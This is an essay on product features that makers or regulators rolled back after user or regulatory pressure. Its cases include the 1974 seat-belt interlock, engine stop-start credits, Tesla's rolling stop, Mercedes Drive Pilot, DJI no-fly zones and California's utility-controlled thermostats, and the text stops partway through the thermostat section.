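# Products That Rolled Back Autonomous Features After User Backlash

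## What counts as a retreat from automation

Many products act without waiting for the user, as when a car brakes, a thermostat turns down the heating at night, or a mail program files a message. Makers sometimes withdraw or weaken such features after complaints. In 1974 the US Congress barred the federal safety regulator from requiring an interlock that kept a car from starting until the people in front had buckled their seat belts. Four days after launching Buzz, a social network inside Gmail, Google announced that the software would suggest people to follow instead of following them automatically. Jackson (2010), in *A new Buzz start-up experience based on your feedback*, credited the change to complaints from users. In December 2025 OpenAI removed, for most ChatGPT users, a router that had chosen which of its models answered each question.

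A retreat is a step by a maker or regulator that takes authority away from an autonomous feature after its launch or formal proposal. Retreats can help show whether market pressure reliably favors designs that keep a person in the decision. Market pressure here means the effect on a maker of customers buying, leaving, using a product less or switching a feature off. Law, liability and press coverage also influence makers, so a retreat is weak evidence about markets unless we know which of these pressures led to it.

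An autonomous feature is a function that acts, or blocks an action, without the user asking for it at that moment. This is narrower than automation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard chapter *Automation* (2003) defines automation as a device or system independently performing a function that a human used to carry out. A washing machine fits that definition but is not an autonomous feature, because it runs only when somebody presses the button. The seat-belt interlock is an autonomous feature, even though it only stopped the engine from starting.

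Three other terms describe how much control a person has. In advisory mode, the system suggests or warns, and the person acts. With a human in the loop, the system's action takes effect only after a person approves it. An override is the user's power to stop or reverse an automatic action. It gives the user less control than approval does, because the action goes ahead unless the user steps in.

### Levels of automation

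Engineers have graded such designs since 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment. The scale is still in use. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces a line from it through the levels of driving automation to AI agents. The scale's best-known version appears in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens. The table applies their ten levels to a household thermostat at bedtime.

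| Level | What the thermostat does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help. The occupant picks a temperature and turns the dial. |
| 2 | Displays every setting available for the night. |
| 3 | Displays a short list: 16, 17 or 18 degrees. |
| 4 | Displays one suggestion, 17 degrees. |
| 5 | Displays the suggestion and carries it out if the occupant approves. |
| 6 | Announces 17 degrees and switches to it in ten minutes unless the occupant vetoes the change. |
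| 7 | Switches to 17 degrees, then reports the change. |
| 8 | Switches, and reports only if the occupant asks. |
| 9 | Switches, and reports only if its own program calls for a report. |
| 10 | Switches, reports nothing, and does not respond to the dial. |

At levels 2 to 4 the thermostat is in advisory mode, and at level 5 it has a human in the loop. From level 6 upward it is an autonomous feature, and the occupant has at most an override. The on-screen messages at levels 5 and 6 might differ by only a few words, but if the occupant has already fallen asleep, the temperature changes at level 6 and not at level 5.

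Parasuraman and colleagues also split a task into four functions: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Each function can have its own level of automation. A thermostat might, without human help, detect movement in the house and predict when everyone will be out, but only display a suggested temperature. A retreat can therefore apply to some functions and not others. If a maker lets the occupant choose the temperature again but leaves the motion sensors running, the change doesn't help someone who complained about the sensors.

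Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published descriptions of the scale more seriously than anyone expected. A single scale encourages the idea that better technology belongs at a higher level. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues against this idea and treats autonomy as something a developer chooses, separately from what the system is able to do. A simple program that runs unattended therefore has more autonomy than a highly capable agent that must consult its user before every step. On this view, a retreat need not mean that the technology failed, since a software update can move a thermostat from level 7 to level 4 without any change to its sensors.

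### Five forms of retreat

Suppose a thermostat lowers the heating whenever it detects an empty house, and enough owners complain that the maker decides to respond. The maker has roughly five options, which differ most in what happens to an owner who does nothing.

| Form of retreat | What the maker changes | If the owner does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | An update deletes the function. | The heating stays as it was. |
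| Off by default | The function remains, but each owner must switch it on. | The heating stays as it was. |
| Advisory mode | The owner gets a message suggesting a lower setting. | The heating stays as it was. |
| Added off switch | The function works as before, and the menu gains a way to disable it. | The heating goes down. |
| Redesign that keeps the automation | The thermostat waits an hour longer, or uses a better sensor, before it acts. | The heating goes down. |

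A change to a human in the loop, where the thermostat acts only after the owner taps "yes", belongs with advisory mode, since in both designs nothing happens until a person responds. Switching a feature to "off by default" is a less clear case. Owners must now opt in, where before they had to act to refuse the feature, but they consent only once. After that, the thermostat lowers the heating without consulting anyone, so an owner who opted in last winter has no more say over tonight's temperature than before the change.

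An off switch is easily mistaken for human approval, and makers have an obvious interest in the confusion. Approval is given for a particular action before it happens. An off switch helps only if the owner knows it exists, notices what the device, such as a thermostat, is doing, and gets to the menu before the harm is done. It also applies to every automatic adjustment at once, so an owner who likes nine out of ten must keep all of them or none. Feng and colleagues make the same distinction in their autonomy scale, which has five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The approver signs off on consequential actions. The observer, at the highest level of autonomy, can read the activity log, but the only control is an emergency switch that shuts everything down.

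Approval can also be a formality. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems of the approver role, since people who see many requests stop reading them. They also point out that if only one easy click separates an approver's agent from a fully autonomous one, the two carry similar risks. The design of the approval request matters too. Google's revised Buzz screen asked users to approve a list of people to follow, but Google still ticked the names in advance, The Register (2010) noted.

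Makers may prefer the milder forms partly because removing a feature angers people too. In *User Driven Functionality Deletion for Mobile Apps*, Nayebi, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2023) asked 297 app users how they felt when a function they had been using disappeared. About half reported negative feelings, a third were neutral and roughly one in seven were positive. About half also said they had changed how they used the app. The researchers recruited respondents through their own social media contacts and asked about deleted functions of every sort, so the figures do not apply directly to autonomous features. Still, they suggest why a company facing angry users might add a switch before it deletes anything. One case can pass through several forms in this way, with a redesign in the first month and a removal in the sixth.

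### Who forced the change, and what users objected to

Rollbacks differ in who or what forced the change. Users may switch the feature off, work around it or buy something else, or they may organize complaints that journalists then spread. A regulator or legislature may order the change, or the maker may fear lawsuits. The firm's own records may also show that the feature costs too much to run or that hardly anyone uses it. Backlash covers refusal, public complaint and organized protest, but only some of this is market pressure, such as customers leaving. When a company drops a feature purely because it uses too much computing power, it is responding to its own costs, so the case is little evidence of what customers wanted.

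It is hard to tell what counts as a retreat from automation because companies seldom explain their decisions. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 campaigns against algorithms that critics considered harmful, from chatbots to the scoring systems that public agencies use to allocate care. It sorted the outcomes into four groups: the owner repaired the algorithm, changed nothing, abandoned it by choice, or abandoned it because of law or policy. Most of the abandonments were by choice. Few owners published reasons, and those who did mostly cited the harm. Johnson and colleagues suspect that shareholders and financial projections also played a part, though public documents do not show it.

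"By choice" is a loose category. Oregon's human services department stopped using an algorithm that screened child welfare calls, and Johnson and colleagues count this as the department's own decision. But it came two weeks after a critical Associated Press story, and a US senator had contacted the department about racial bias in the tool. The case could as fairly be classified as a response to press coverage or political pressure. When several pressures act together, the order of events is often the best evidence available, but it doesn't prove the cause.

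They found that algorithms in consumer products were abandoned faster than those that organizations used on people who might not know of them, because consumers can see the algorithm and have some power to resist it. They also found that court cases were slow and expensive. The lawyers who challenged Idaho's method of setting home care budgets worked 2,000 hours and spent over $40,000 on experts before they secured a settlement. Users who can switch to another product have a quicker remedy.

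The volume of public complaints is a poor guide to how many customers are leaving. In the survey by Nayebi and colleagues, about 17% of users said they sometimes or often wrote a review after an app lost a function, while nearly 64% said they at least sometimes looked for an alternative app. If people react similarly to unwanted automation, which the survey did not test, then much of the market pressure on a maker is visible only in its own usage data.

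Rollbacks also differ in what people objected to. Some objections are to errors, as when a thermostat treats a sleeping occupant as absent and the bedroom goes cold. People can also object to losing control, even when the temperature the thermostat chooses is sensible. They may object that they never consented to the feature, for instance if it arrived in an overnight update, or that it invades their privacy by recording when the house is empty. Finally, the feature may burden users for someone else's benefit, as when the household puts up with the discomfort and the electricity company keeps most of the saving.

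The kind of objection affects which form of retreat can settle it. Better sensors fix errors, but they don't help an owner who never agreed to the feature, and more sensing makes the privacy complaint worse. Johnson and colleagues found the same pattern in their campaigns. Critics often objected to more than malfunction, and making a system more accurate didn't address the harms that came from its existence. A complaint about consent is therefore likely to come back if the maker responds with a more accurate version. An off switch is a better response to loss of control, at least for owners who find it.

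### What a collection of retreats cannot show

A list of thirty or forty retreats cannot show that backlash works, because it includes only the cases that ended in a retreat, a bias called selection on the outcome. The list can show how many retreats followed a backlash, but judging whether backlash works requires knowing how often it led to a retreat, which means also counting the complaints that led nowhere.

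Cases of retreat after a backlash can't show on their own whether backlash makes retreat more likely. In an invented example, makers launch 1,000 autonomous features and 100 of them provoke a backlash. Makers retreat on 30 of those 100, and on 270 of the other 900 because the features were expensive, buggy or drew little interest. The retreat rate is 30% in both groups, so on these figures backlash made no difference. If makers had retreated on only 9 of the other 900, the rate without backlash would be 1%, and backlash would appear to have a large effect. A researcher who searched the news only for retreats after a backlash would find the same 30 cases in both scenarios.

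Political scientists have long warned that choosing cases by their outcomes can change a study's conclusions. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), Barbara Geddes retested the arguments of three well-known comparative politics studies on cases chosen without regard to outcome, and the conclusions changed each time.

Later writers questioned how widely the warning applies. David Collier and James Mahoney, in *Insights and Pitfalls* (1996), argue that many disputes over selection bias are disagreements about the appropriate frame of comparison, which has to be settled before anyone can say whether a study is biased. That seems right for product history. A set of retreats is suitable for studying what forms retreats take or which objections lie behind them, but it is misleading about how often backlash succeeds or whether it works better than doing nothing.

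Johnson and colleagues got a somewhat fairer sample by collecting campaigns whether or not they had succeeded. Owners had abandoned 24 of their 40 algorithms, and 16 were still in use. That 60% is a poor estimate of how often campaigns succeed, because they chose cases partly for the amount of public documentation, which favors campaigns that drew attention, and counted an algorithm as abandoned if even one of its users had dropped it. PredPol, a predictive policing product, counts as abandoned under that rule, although only some of the dozens of US police departments that had used it had stopped. Their sample also leaves out features that annoyed people who never organized, and features that makers dropped without a campaign. Estimating the effect of backlash would take a list of launches that records whether users objected to each feature and whether it survived. Johnson and colleagues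 did not set out to build one, and for consumer products the nearest substitutes are cases where the automation stayed despite complaints, along with usage records that cover the people who never complained.

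## Cars and drones: interlocks, engine stop-start, driver assistance and no-fly zones

### The seat-belt interlock

The 1974 seat-belt interlock is unusually well documented because researchers measured seat-belt use before, during and after the requirement. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), a review of technologies for increasing seat-belt use, compiles those measurements.

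The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, always meant the interlock to be secondary to passive restraints, chiefly airbags, which protect people without any action on their part. From January 1972 it let carmakers choose between passive restraints and a reminder, a buzzer and flashing light that ran for at least a minute if the car was in gear and somebody in front was unbelted. Nearly all of them chose the reminder. Drivers could silence it by leaving the belt buckled behind the seat or knotting it so that it could not retract. When passive restraints were clearly going to be late, NHTSA ordered interlocks on all 1974-model cars, effective August 15, 1973.

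The interlock defeated both tricks by checking the order of events. It counted a belt's movement only after a sensor detected someone in the seat. The starter then worked only if the belt at each occupied front seat was latched or had been pulled out more than four inches from its stowed position. Buckling a belt behind the seat before sitting down no longer helped. If someone unfastened a belt on the road, a warning sounded.

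NHTSA did little testing beforehand. The Transportation Research Board found only one study that the agency had paid for, a trial by J. B. Cohen and A. S. Brown using rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 23% of trips in cars with no system, 51% and 49% in two groups of cars with reminders, and 56% in cars with the interlock. Belt use was significantly higher with any system than with none, but not significantly higher with the interlock than with a buzzer. About a third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system in their own car, and drivers with the more demanding systems liked them less. Cohen and Brown reported these results in April 1973, four months before the rule took effect.

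Renters are a poor guide to owners, since someone who has a car for two days has little reason to tamper with it. An earlier Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of privately owned cars found no significant effect from the buzzer. Two later street counts measured the interlock. L. S. Robertson's count, published in 1975, covered drivers at 138 sites in and around six US cities. In 1976 A. Westefeld and B. M. Phillips reported a count in 19 cities for NHTSA and a trial in Phoenix of the reminders that replaced the interlock.

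| Study | No system | Reminder only | Interlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Brown, rental cars | 23% | 51% and 49% | 56% |
| Robertson, street counts | 23% (1972 models) | 25% (1972 models), 28% (1973 models) | 59% |
| Westefeld and Phillips, street counts | not counted | about 28% | about 67% |
| Westefeld and Phillips, Phoenix rental cars | 12.8% | 13.1% (eight-second reminder) | not tested |

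The Phoenix figures count only drivers who wore both lap and shoulder belts, so they are lower throughout. On the street, the interlock raised belt use by more than 30 percentage points over the 1973 reminder, compared with five to seven in the rental trial, probably because owners had already found ways around the buzzer and renters hadn't bothered. The gain was larger still for shoulder belts. In Robertson's count, 48% of drivers in interlock cars wore lap and shoulder belts together, compared with 7% in 1973 models. People who buy a new car may differ from people driving last year's, but belt use hardly varied between 1972 and 1973 models, so the age of the car probably explains little of the jump.

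Robertson's figure of 59% means that 41% of drivers were unbelted in cars designed not to start unless the driver buckled up. They had disconnected the system, pulled the belt out without latching it, or unbuckled after starting. Westefeld and Phillips found that the early gains shrank as more motorists did these things. This widespread refusal was visible on the road before the law changed.

The 1974 law barred NHTSA from requiring the seat-belt interlock or a continuous buzzer. For cars built after February 1975, the agency instead required a warning light lasting four to eight seconds and a chime of similar length that sounded if the driver was unbelted. The Transportation Research Board found no empirical reason for that duration, which was still the federal standard when the Board reported in 2004. In the Phoenix trial, Westefeld and Phillips fitted 818 rental cars with various reminders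 and recorded 5,429 drivers leaving the airport. Of the drivers with no reminder, 12.8% wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 13.1% of those with the new eight-second reminder.

A difference of 0.3 points is far too small to distinguish from chance. If the observations were spread evenly over the control group and the six kinds of reminder, the margin of error on that comparison would be about three points either way. The trial could have missed a small benefit, but not one as large as the interlock's. Reminders could still be useful. Westefeld and Phillips concluded that the best design would add both a light that stayed on until the driver buckled and the interlock's check on the order of sitting and buckling. Congress and NHTSA had replaced a device that worked for a majority of drivers with about the weakest form of reminder available.

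### Who killed the interlock

Public anger is the usual explanation for the interlock's rollback. Jerry Mashaw, a Yale law professor who co-wrote a history of US car safety regulation, said in an interview for *When New Seat Belt Laws Drew Fire* (Roos, 2020) that Congress received more letters complaining about the interlock than about the "Saturday Night Massacre", President Nixon's 1973 firing of the prosecutor investigating him.

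Mother Jones, a US investigative magazine, offered a different account in 1977, in which Ford had promoted the interlock as a way to avoid airbags. According to the magazine, Henry Ford II persuaded Chrysler's president to support the idea in late 1970, the two men met Nixon, and the pressure for airbags eased. Ford later gave nearly $50,000 to Nixon's re-election campaign. As the interlock rule approached, Representative Louis Wyman prepared the amendment that would end it. The magazine reported that some congressional staff believed Ford had written the text, and that car lobbyists helped it pass.

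Both accounts can be true. Lobbyists may have drafted the amendment and chosen its timing, but they did not cause the resistance among drivers. A third of Cohen and Brown's drivers said they would disconnect the system, and Robertson's observers counted cars that had been tampered with. The claim about who wrote the amendment rests on unnamed staff cited in an article that was openly hostile to Ford. If the industry's aim was to stop the airbag, it only delayed it, because NHTSA went back to passive restraints and issued a new rule in 1977. Drivers seem to have supplied the reason for the repeal, but it is harder to say whether Congress would have moved so fast without the carmakers.

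Market pressure played very little part in this. Every new 1974 car had to have an interlock, so buyers who hated it could not switch to a maker that left it out. Instead, people disabled the device and wrote to Congress. The interlock's disappearance after Congress banned the requirement looks most like a market verdict, because carmakers could still have offered it as a selling point. Thirty years later, the Transportation Research Board found carmakers still wary of intrusive belt technology.

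People objected mainly to losing control. The interlock stopped drivers from even idling the engine unbelted. In a 1978 national survey, Americans preferred by two to one that the government require automatic crash protection rather than "force" behavior through an interlock or fines. An airbag gives the occupant less control than an interlock does, because it fires automatically, but it requires nothing of the occupant until a crash. So the reaction to the interlock is weak evidence that people wanted to make the safety decision themselves, and many seem to have wanted not to be bothered with it.

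Carmakers also backed away from automatic seat belts, which they had adopted as a cheap way to meet the passive-restraint rule. Some ran along a track above the door and wrapped around the occupant. Roos recounts that consumers feared being trapped in a burning car, and carmakers added a release latch, which made the belt easy to disconnect. General Motors attached one design to the door so the belt would swing into place as the door closed, but people nearly always unlatched it and used it as an ordinary belt. Field studies still found that it raised belt use. The industry eventually switched to airbags, and belt use climbed to 75% by 2002, largely because states passed and enforced belt laws.

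### Engine stop-start

Engine stop-start shuts off the engine when a car stops and restarts it when the driver lifts a foot from the brake. Unlike the interlock, it was never compulsory in the United States, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rewarded carmakers for using it. Carmakers had to keep the average carbon dioxide emissions of their cars under a limit, and in 2012 the agency created credits for technologies whose savings the standard laboratory tests did not fully capture.

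The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) set the credit for stop-start at 2.5 grams of carbon dioxide per mile for a passenger car and 4.4 for a light truck if warm air kept circulating in the cabin while the engine was off, and at 1.5 and 2.9 grams if it did not. The standard credits for stop-start and other listed items, such as efficient headlights and heat-reflecting paint, could together lower a carmaker's fleet average by at most 10 grams per mile. These credits were in addition to any fuel saving recorded in the ordinary tests.

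A car earned the stop-start credit only if the EPA had determined that stop-start was its "predominant operating mode". *What Does the EPA's Repeal of Previous Emission Standards Mean for Consumers?* (Bell, 2026) describes how, on most cars with an off button, the feature comes back on the next time the driver starts the car. This is probably because a system that the owner could switch off permanently might well have failed the EPA's test. The same regulations explicitly required a reset for air conditioning. The driver could select outside air, but the system had to return to recirculated air at the next start. The EPA therefore influenced the stop-start default, although drivers experienced it as the carmaker's choice.

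Stop-start spread quickly under this arrangement. The EPA's vehicle trends report (2026) found it in fewer than 1% of vehicles in the 2012 model year and in 58% of new gasoline vehicles other than hybrids in 2024. Teague, in *The EPA Has Set Its Sights on Stop-Start Technologies*, gives an EPA estimate of 62% for 2023 models. Bell found from Cars.com data that stop-start was standard on about 65% of new vehicles in the 2022 model year and around 74% in 2026. These percentages cover different groups of vehicles, but about two-thirds of new vehicles is a reasonable summary.

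WardsAuto's *Have Stop-Start Systems Been Worth It?* notes that, besides credits, US fuel-economy standards encouraged the technology, particularly from the 2017 model year, as did Chinese emission rules. A carmaker selling one design in several countries had several reasons to include it.

Stop-start saves fuel, and how much depends on how long a car idles. The Autopian's *The EPA Just Eliminated Automaker Benefits For Stop-Start Tech* collects the tests. In 2014 AAA, the US motorists' association, measured savings of up to 7% on the EPA's urban driving cycle, worth about $179 over 15,000 miles in a car that gets 20 miles per gallon. A 2023 study published by the engineering society SAE found improvements of 7.27% on the standard city test and 26.4% on a cycle that simulates New York traffic. Highway drivers save much less. Bell reports that a Cars.com editor's household Subaru saved 5.3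 gallons in 19,804 miles of mostly highway driving.

These numbers help explain the resentment. A driver in steady traffic saves a few dollars a year but loses a smooth start at every light, while the carmaker collects a credit for every car it sells. Early versions were also clumsy, and The Autopian blames them for the feature's bad reputation, though it finds recent ones much smoother. Some owners worked around the feature themselves, as owners had with the interlock. One reader of The Autopian described an add-on module for a Mazda that presses the off button each time the car starts.

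It is unclear how many drivers felt this strongly. The Institute for Energy Research, a US advocacy group, reports that stop-start accounted for more than 1% of the car defect complaints in a federal database in 2022. That is a lot for one feature, but the complaints may come from drivers whose engines failed to restart as well as from those who disliked the feature. When EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin promised in 2025 to fix the rules, he wrote that "everyone hates" stop-start. The agency's later announcement supported this with remarks he had heard while traveling in all 50 states. Nobody has shown that the dislike was universal, and many readers who commented on The Autopian's article said they didn't mind the feature.

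On February 12, 2026, the EPA abolished the off-cycle credit for engine stop-start. EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Eliminates Off-Cycle Credit for Almost Universally Hated Start-Stop Feature* (2026) presents the decision as a response to drivers. Another release from the same day, EPA's *President Trump and Administrator Zeldin Deliver Single Largest Deregulatory Action* (2026), describes a broader repeal. The agency had withdrawn its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, which ended every federal greenhouse-gas standard for vehicles, including all the credits. Zeldin called the end of the stop-start credit "an added bonus". The administration had legal and political reasons to repeal the standards whatever drivers thought of stop-start, so the complaints explain how the EPA publicized the decision better than why it made it.

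The decision changed the reward for including stop-start but did not remove the feature from any car. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy spoke of abolishing a stop-start "requirement", but Hyundai pointed out in a statement to Cars.com that there had been none.

### What carmakers did after the credit ended

In May 2026 Ram, Stellantis's truck brand, confirmed that no version of its 2027 Rumble Bee, a sporty pickup, would have stop-start. Hurd (2026), in *Ram Scraps Auto-Stop/Start, Mild Hybrid for Stripped-Down Muscle Trucks*, thought this was the first 2027 model to drop the feature entirely since the credit ended. In August Ram extended the change to the mainstream Ram 1500 with the 5.7-liter Hemi V8, according to Motor1's *Ram's Hemi V8 Is Losing Its Hybrid System*.

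Ram's retreat from stop-start was narrower than the headlines suggested. Pickup Truck Talk's *2027 Ram 1500 Changes* (2026) reports that the truck's six-cylinder engines keep the feature, while the Hemi loses it because Ram is phasing out that engine's eTorque system, a belt-driven motor-generator with a 48-volt battery that handled the restarts. Ram has not said that the rule change caused the decision. Its spokesman told Hurd that the company weighs "customer preferences, regulatory requirements, and overall vehicle design". Hemi buyers are enthusiasts who pay up to $1,200 extra for the engine, so Ram may well have been listening to them in particular. But the change also came with a cheaper, simpler powertrain, so it can't be credited to complaints alone.

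Other carmakers mostly waited. Hyundai and Volvo told Cars.com that they were still assessing the new rules. Ford welcomed the decision without announcing any change to its vehicles, and Toyota referred questions to the industry's trade association. In August, General Motors had still not told Pickup Truck Talk whether its new V8 pickups would have stop-start.

Pickup Truck Talk's *Auto Start-Stop Isn't Going Away Overnight* (2026) gives practical reasons for delay: long supplier contracts, dashboards designed around the button, and the risk that a court or a later administration restores the old rules. Sam Fiorani of the forecasting firm AutoForecast Solutions thinks the systems could come out fairly quickly, but expects many makers to keep the hardware to avoid falling behind in other countries. Bell and The Autopian both expected carmakers to keep the feature but stop it from switching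 itself back on at every start. With the "predominant operating mode" condition gone, a carmaker could do that at little cost, and it would answer the complaint about control without giving up the fuel saving.

In August 2021, Ford offered US buyers of the F-150 pickup an option that deleted stop-start, because of a chip shortage rather than user backlash. *Ford now offering Auto Start-Stop Removal option on F-150s* (2021) reproduces the dealer bulletin, which describes the option as a way for customers to get their trucks sooner. Ford warned that the deletion would affect fuel economy and said it would print new figures on the window label.

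Overall, regulators largely drove the spread of stop-start and then ended the reward for it. Drivers objected to losing control at each stop and to putting up with a nuisance that saved them little, but the feature kept spreading through fourteen years of complaints. Their dislike may matter more now that the reward is gone and the other main federal incentive is shrinking. O'Neill (2026), in *GM Could Be The Biggest Winner Of US Emissions Rules Rollback*, reports a cut in the fuel-economy requirement from 50.4 to 34.9 miles per gallon. If buyers care as much as Zeldin believes, the share of new cars with stop-start should fall steeply over the next few model years. Bell expects a fall to begin with the 2027 models. A slow decline would suggest that most buyers did not much mind the feature, though it could also mean that carmakers expect the rules to return.

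### Driver assistance: Tesla's rolling stop and Mercedes's Drive Pilot

Tesla later withdrew one function of its Full Self-Driving software, though drivers had not asked it to. In October 2020 the company began giving selected owners a test version of the software, which steers, brakes and turns while the driver supervises. The function let the car pass through an all-way stop without halting, at up to 5.6 miles per hour. It worked only if the owner had enabled it in the settings, every road at the intersection had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less, and the car detected no relevant moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Many human drivers do the same, but US traffic laws require a complete stop.

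After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla agreed to recall 53,822 cars. It removed the rolling-stop function through an over-the-air software update, so owners did not have to visit a workshop. The company said it knew of no related crashes or injuries. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said there had been no safety issue because the car slowed to about two miles per hour and continued only with a clear view.

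The regulator was almost entirely responsible for this rollback. Tesla had no commercial reason to withdraw a function that its users had chosen, and the objection was that the car broke the law and put other people at risk. Owners who had selected the setting lost some automation that they wanted. The recall is therefore not evidence that customers prefer to make these decisions themselves, and if anything their settings suggest the opposite. It also left most of the autonomy in place. The car still steered itself to the stop sign and away from it, with the driver watching and able to override.

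Mercedes-Benz went further than Tesla by letting drivers take their eyes off the road, but then drew back. Its Drive Pilot system went on sale in Germany in May 2022 and later in California and Nevada. While it was engaged, the driver could watch a film, but had about ten seconds to take over when prompted. At first it worked only on approved stretches of motorway, in good weather and dense traffic, at up to 60 kilometers per hour in Germany and 40 miles per hour in the United States. Mercedes raised the German limit to 95 kilometers per hour in 2025.

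In January 2026 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Mercedes would leave Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class, its flagship sedan, because of weak demand and high production costs. Reports described this as a pause while the company worked on a more capable version. In the meantime Mercedes focused on MB.Drive Assist Pro, which can follow a route through city streets but requires the driver to keep watching the road.

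By the definitions used here, this change reduces the system's authority but not its scope. The supervised system steers in many more places than Drive Pilot did, but the driver must watch it, so it doesn't need the expensive backup hardware that unsupervised driving requires. The driver can override the system but is not a human in the loop.

Customers played a part in this case by not buying Drive Pilot, but there was no backlash. No one campaigned against it, and no regulator ordered it off the road. The weak sales are poor evidence that drivers preferred to supervise the car, because buyers may have declined a costly option that works only in slow motorway traffic on a dry day simply because it does too little. By contrast, the many drivers who switch off lane-departure systems are refusing a feature they already have. With Drive Pilot, the maker's own costs probably mattered as much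 as the weak sales, and neither reported reason suggests that anyone felt the car had too much control.

### DJI's no-fly zones

The Chinese company DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, had built geofencing into its products for more than a decade. The drone compared its position with a map and would not take off in, or fly into, places such as the areas around major airports. Pilots could unlock some zones themselves by confirming that they had permission, but had to apply to DJI to unlock others. Like the interlock, the software blocked an action that the user had asked for, but it was voluntary, since no US rule required drone makers to include it.

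On January 13, 2025, DJI announced that it would stop enforcing its no-fly zones in the United States. Its apps would show the areas designated by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and former no-fly zones would become "enhanced warning zones", where the pilot gets an alert and decides whether to enter. DJI had made a similar change in parts of Europe a year earlier.

DJI defended the change by arguing that regulators place final responsibility on the operator, and that the FAA now had its own tool in Remote ID, a rule that requires drones to broadcast their identity and location. It also said that commercial pilots and public-safety agencies who were legally allowed to fly had been held up waiting for DJI to unlock a zone, a delay that could matter in a search or a fire. This resembles the thermostat owner's complaint about errors, because the map was less precise than the law and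 blocked legal flights along with illegal ones.

The timing drew criticism because a small drone had struck a firefighting aircraft over the Los Angeles wildfires four days earlier and put it out of service. Brendan Schulman, who had previously run DJI's policy work, called the change a remarkable shift in safety strategy. DJI was also facing a possible US ban over security concerns, and some observers suspected a political motive, which the company denied. DJI had started the change in Europe a year earlier, which supports its denial, because a company reacting to events in Washington or Los Angeles would not have started there.

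Nobody forced DJI to act. The FAA had never asked for geofencing and influenced the decision only indirectly, because Remote ID gave DJI an argument for leaving enforcement to the authorities. Users' complaints about blocked flights were a commercial cost, particularly among professional customers, who buy expensive equipment and need it to take off. Of the vehicle and drone cases, this is the one where market pressure most plausibly favored returning the decision to a person. However, the main evidence is DJI's own account, and a company under political attack had reason to describe its decision as a service to customers and regulators.

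DJI's case is also the one where users' preferences are least reassuring. A driver who defeats a seat-belt interlock mostly endangers themselves, but a pilot who ignores a warning near a runway endangers people in aircraft, who are not DJI's customers and cannot put pressure on the company by refusing to buy its drones. The Phoenix seat-belt trial gives some reason to doubt that a brief alert will protect them much, although a pilot who has just read that an airport is nearby may be more attentive than a driver who has heard the same chime many times.

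## Thermostats controlled by software or by the utility

The electricity company, rather than the owner or the maker, may decide how a home thermostat is set. Supply and demand on a power grid have to match at every moment. To cover the hottest afternoons, utilities keep expensive power plants that stand idle for most of the year, as O'Connor explains in *Electricity Demand Response* (2026), a brief for Colorado's legislature. Utilities can instead use demand response programs, which cut customers' electricity use at those hours, often by adjusting their air conditioning.

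A household enrolls, usually by accepting terms in the thermostat's app or on a website, and gets a payment or discount in return. When power is short, the utility alerts the company that runs the program, which sends a command to every enrolled thermostat. Early programs sent commands by radio pager, and current ones use the internet. The thermostat then raises its setpoint, the temperature at which the air conditioner comes on, typically by two to four degrees Fahrenheit for a few hours. The air conditioner stays off until the house warms to the new setpoint. The occupant can normally cancel the change by turning the thermostat back down.

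Adjusting one home's thermostat saves little power. Mulder (2021), in *Tucker Carlson distorts Texas' smart thermostat energy conservation programs*, reports that CPS Energy, San Antonio's utility, could save 128 megawatts by adjusting 150,000 thermostats, or about 0.85 kilowatts each. A program is therefore useful only if many households join and few override it, which gives planners a reason to make joining compulsory and overriding impossible.

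### California's compulsory thermostat

The California Energy Commission's *2008 Building Energy Efficiency Standards* (2007), a draft of the state's next building code, required central heating and cooling systems to have a "programmable communicating thermostat" with a radio receiver that the owner could not remove. When electricity was expensive, the thermostat would shift its setting by four degrees, but customers could change the setting at any time. In an emergency, the utility could change the setting by any number of degrees, and the device "shall not allow customer changes to thermostat settings".

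Arthur Rosenfeld, one of the commissioners, defended the emergency power as a substitute for rotating blackouts, which he said came once every few years. He told The New York Times that if everyone in the state shared the pain, there would be "a lot less pain to go around" (reprinted by Banderas News as *California Wants to Control Home Thermostats*, 2008). His argument has some merit because a household that refuses to cut back still benefits when its neighbors do.

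The economist Lynne Kiesling, in *Programmable Thermostat Regulations in California*, accepted the thermostats but objected to the compulsion. She argued that utilities had little reason to offer such devices, and that without them nobody could sell households electricity at prices that varied by the hour. But the draft did not define "emergency" for the public. The industry used the term when reserves had fallen to about 5% above expected demand, which had happened only once in the record heat of July 2006. She expected customers to cut back voluntarily when prices were high, though she conceded that there was no evidence yet on whether they would do so enough.

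The first objections came on December 14, 2007, in *Comments of The Utility Reform Network* (2007), which TURN filed on behalf of residential and small commercial customers. TURN objected that the commission had counted the cost of the thermostats but not of the communications they needed, and that the utilities were claiming the same savings a second time to justify their new electricity meters. These objections concerned cost, and TURN did not oppose remote control as such. In other comments, it credited Southern California Edison's program for switching air conditioners off and on, which covered more than 400 megawatts, with avoiding investment in local power lines.

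Control of the thermostats became the issue in January 2008, after Joseph Somsel attacked the proposal in American Thinker, a conservative web magazine, and talk radio took it up. Mark Toney of TURN now called it a "Big Brother thermostat program". Electricity Forum's *State proposes to take control of home temps* reported that a San Diego consumer group and a builders' association also wanted an override, and that officials were promising health exemptions the draft did not contain.

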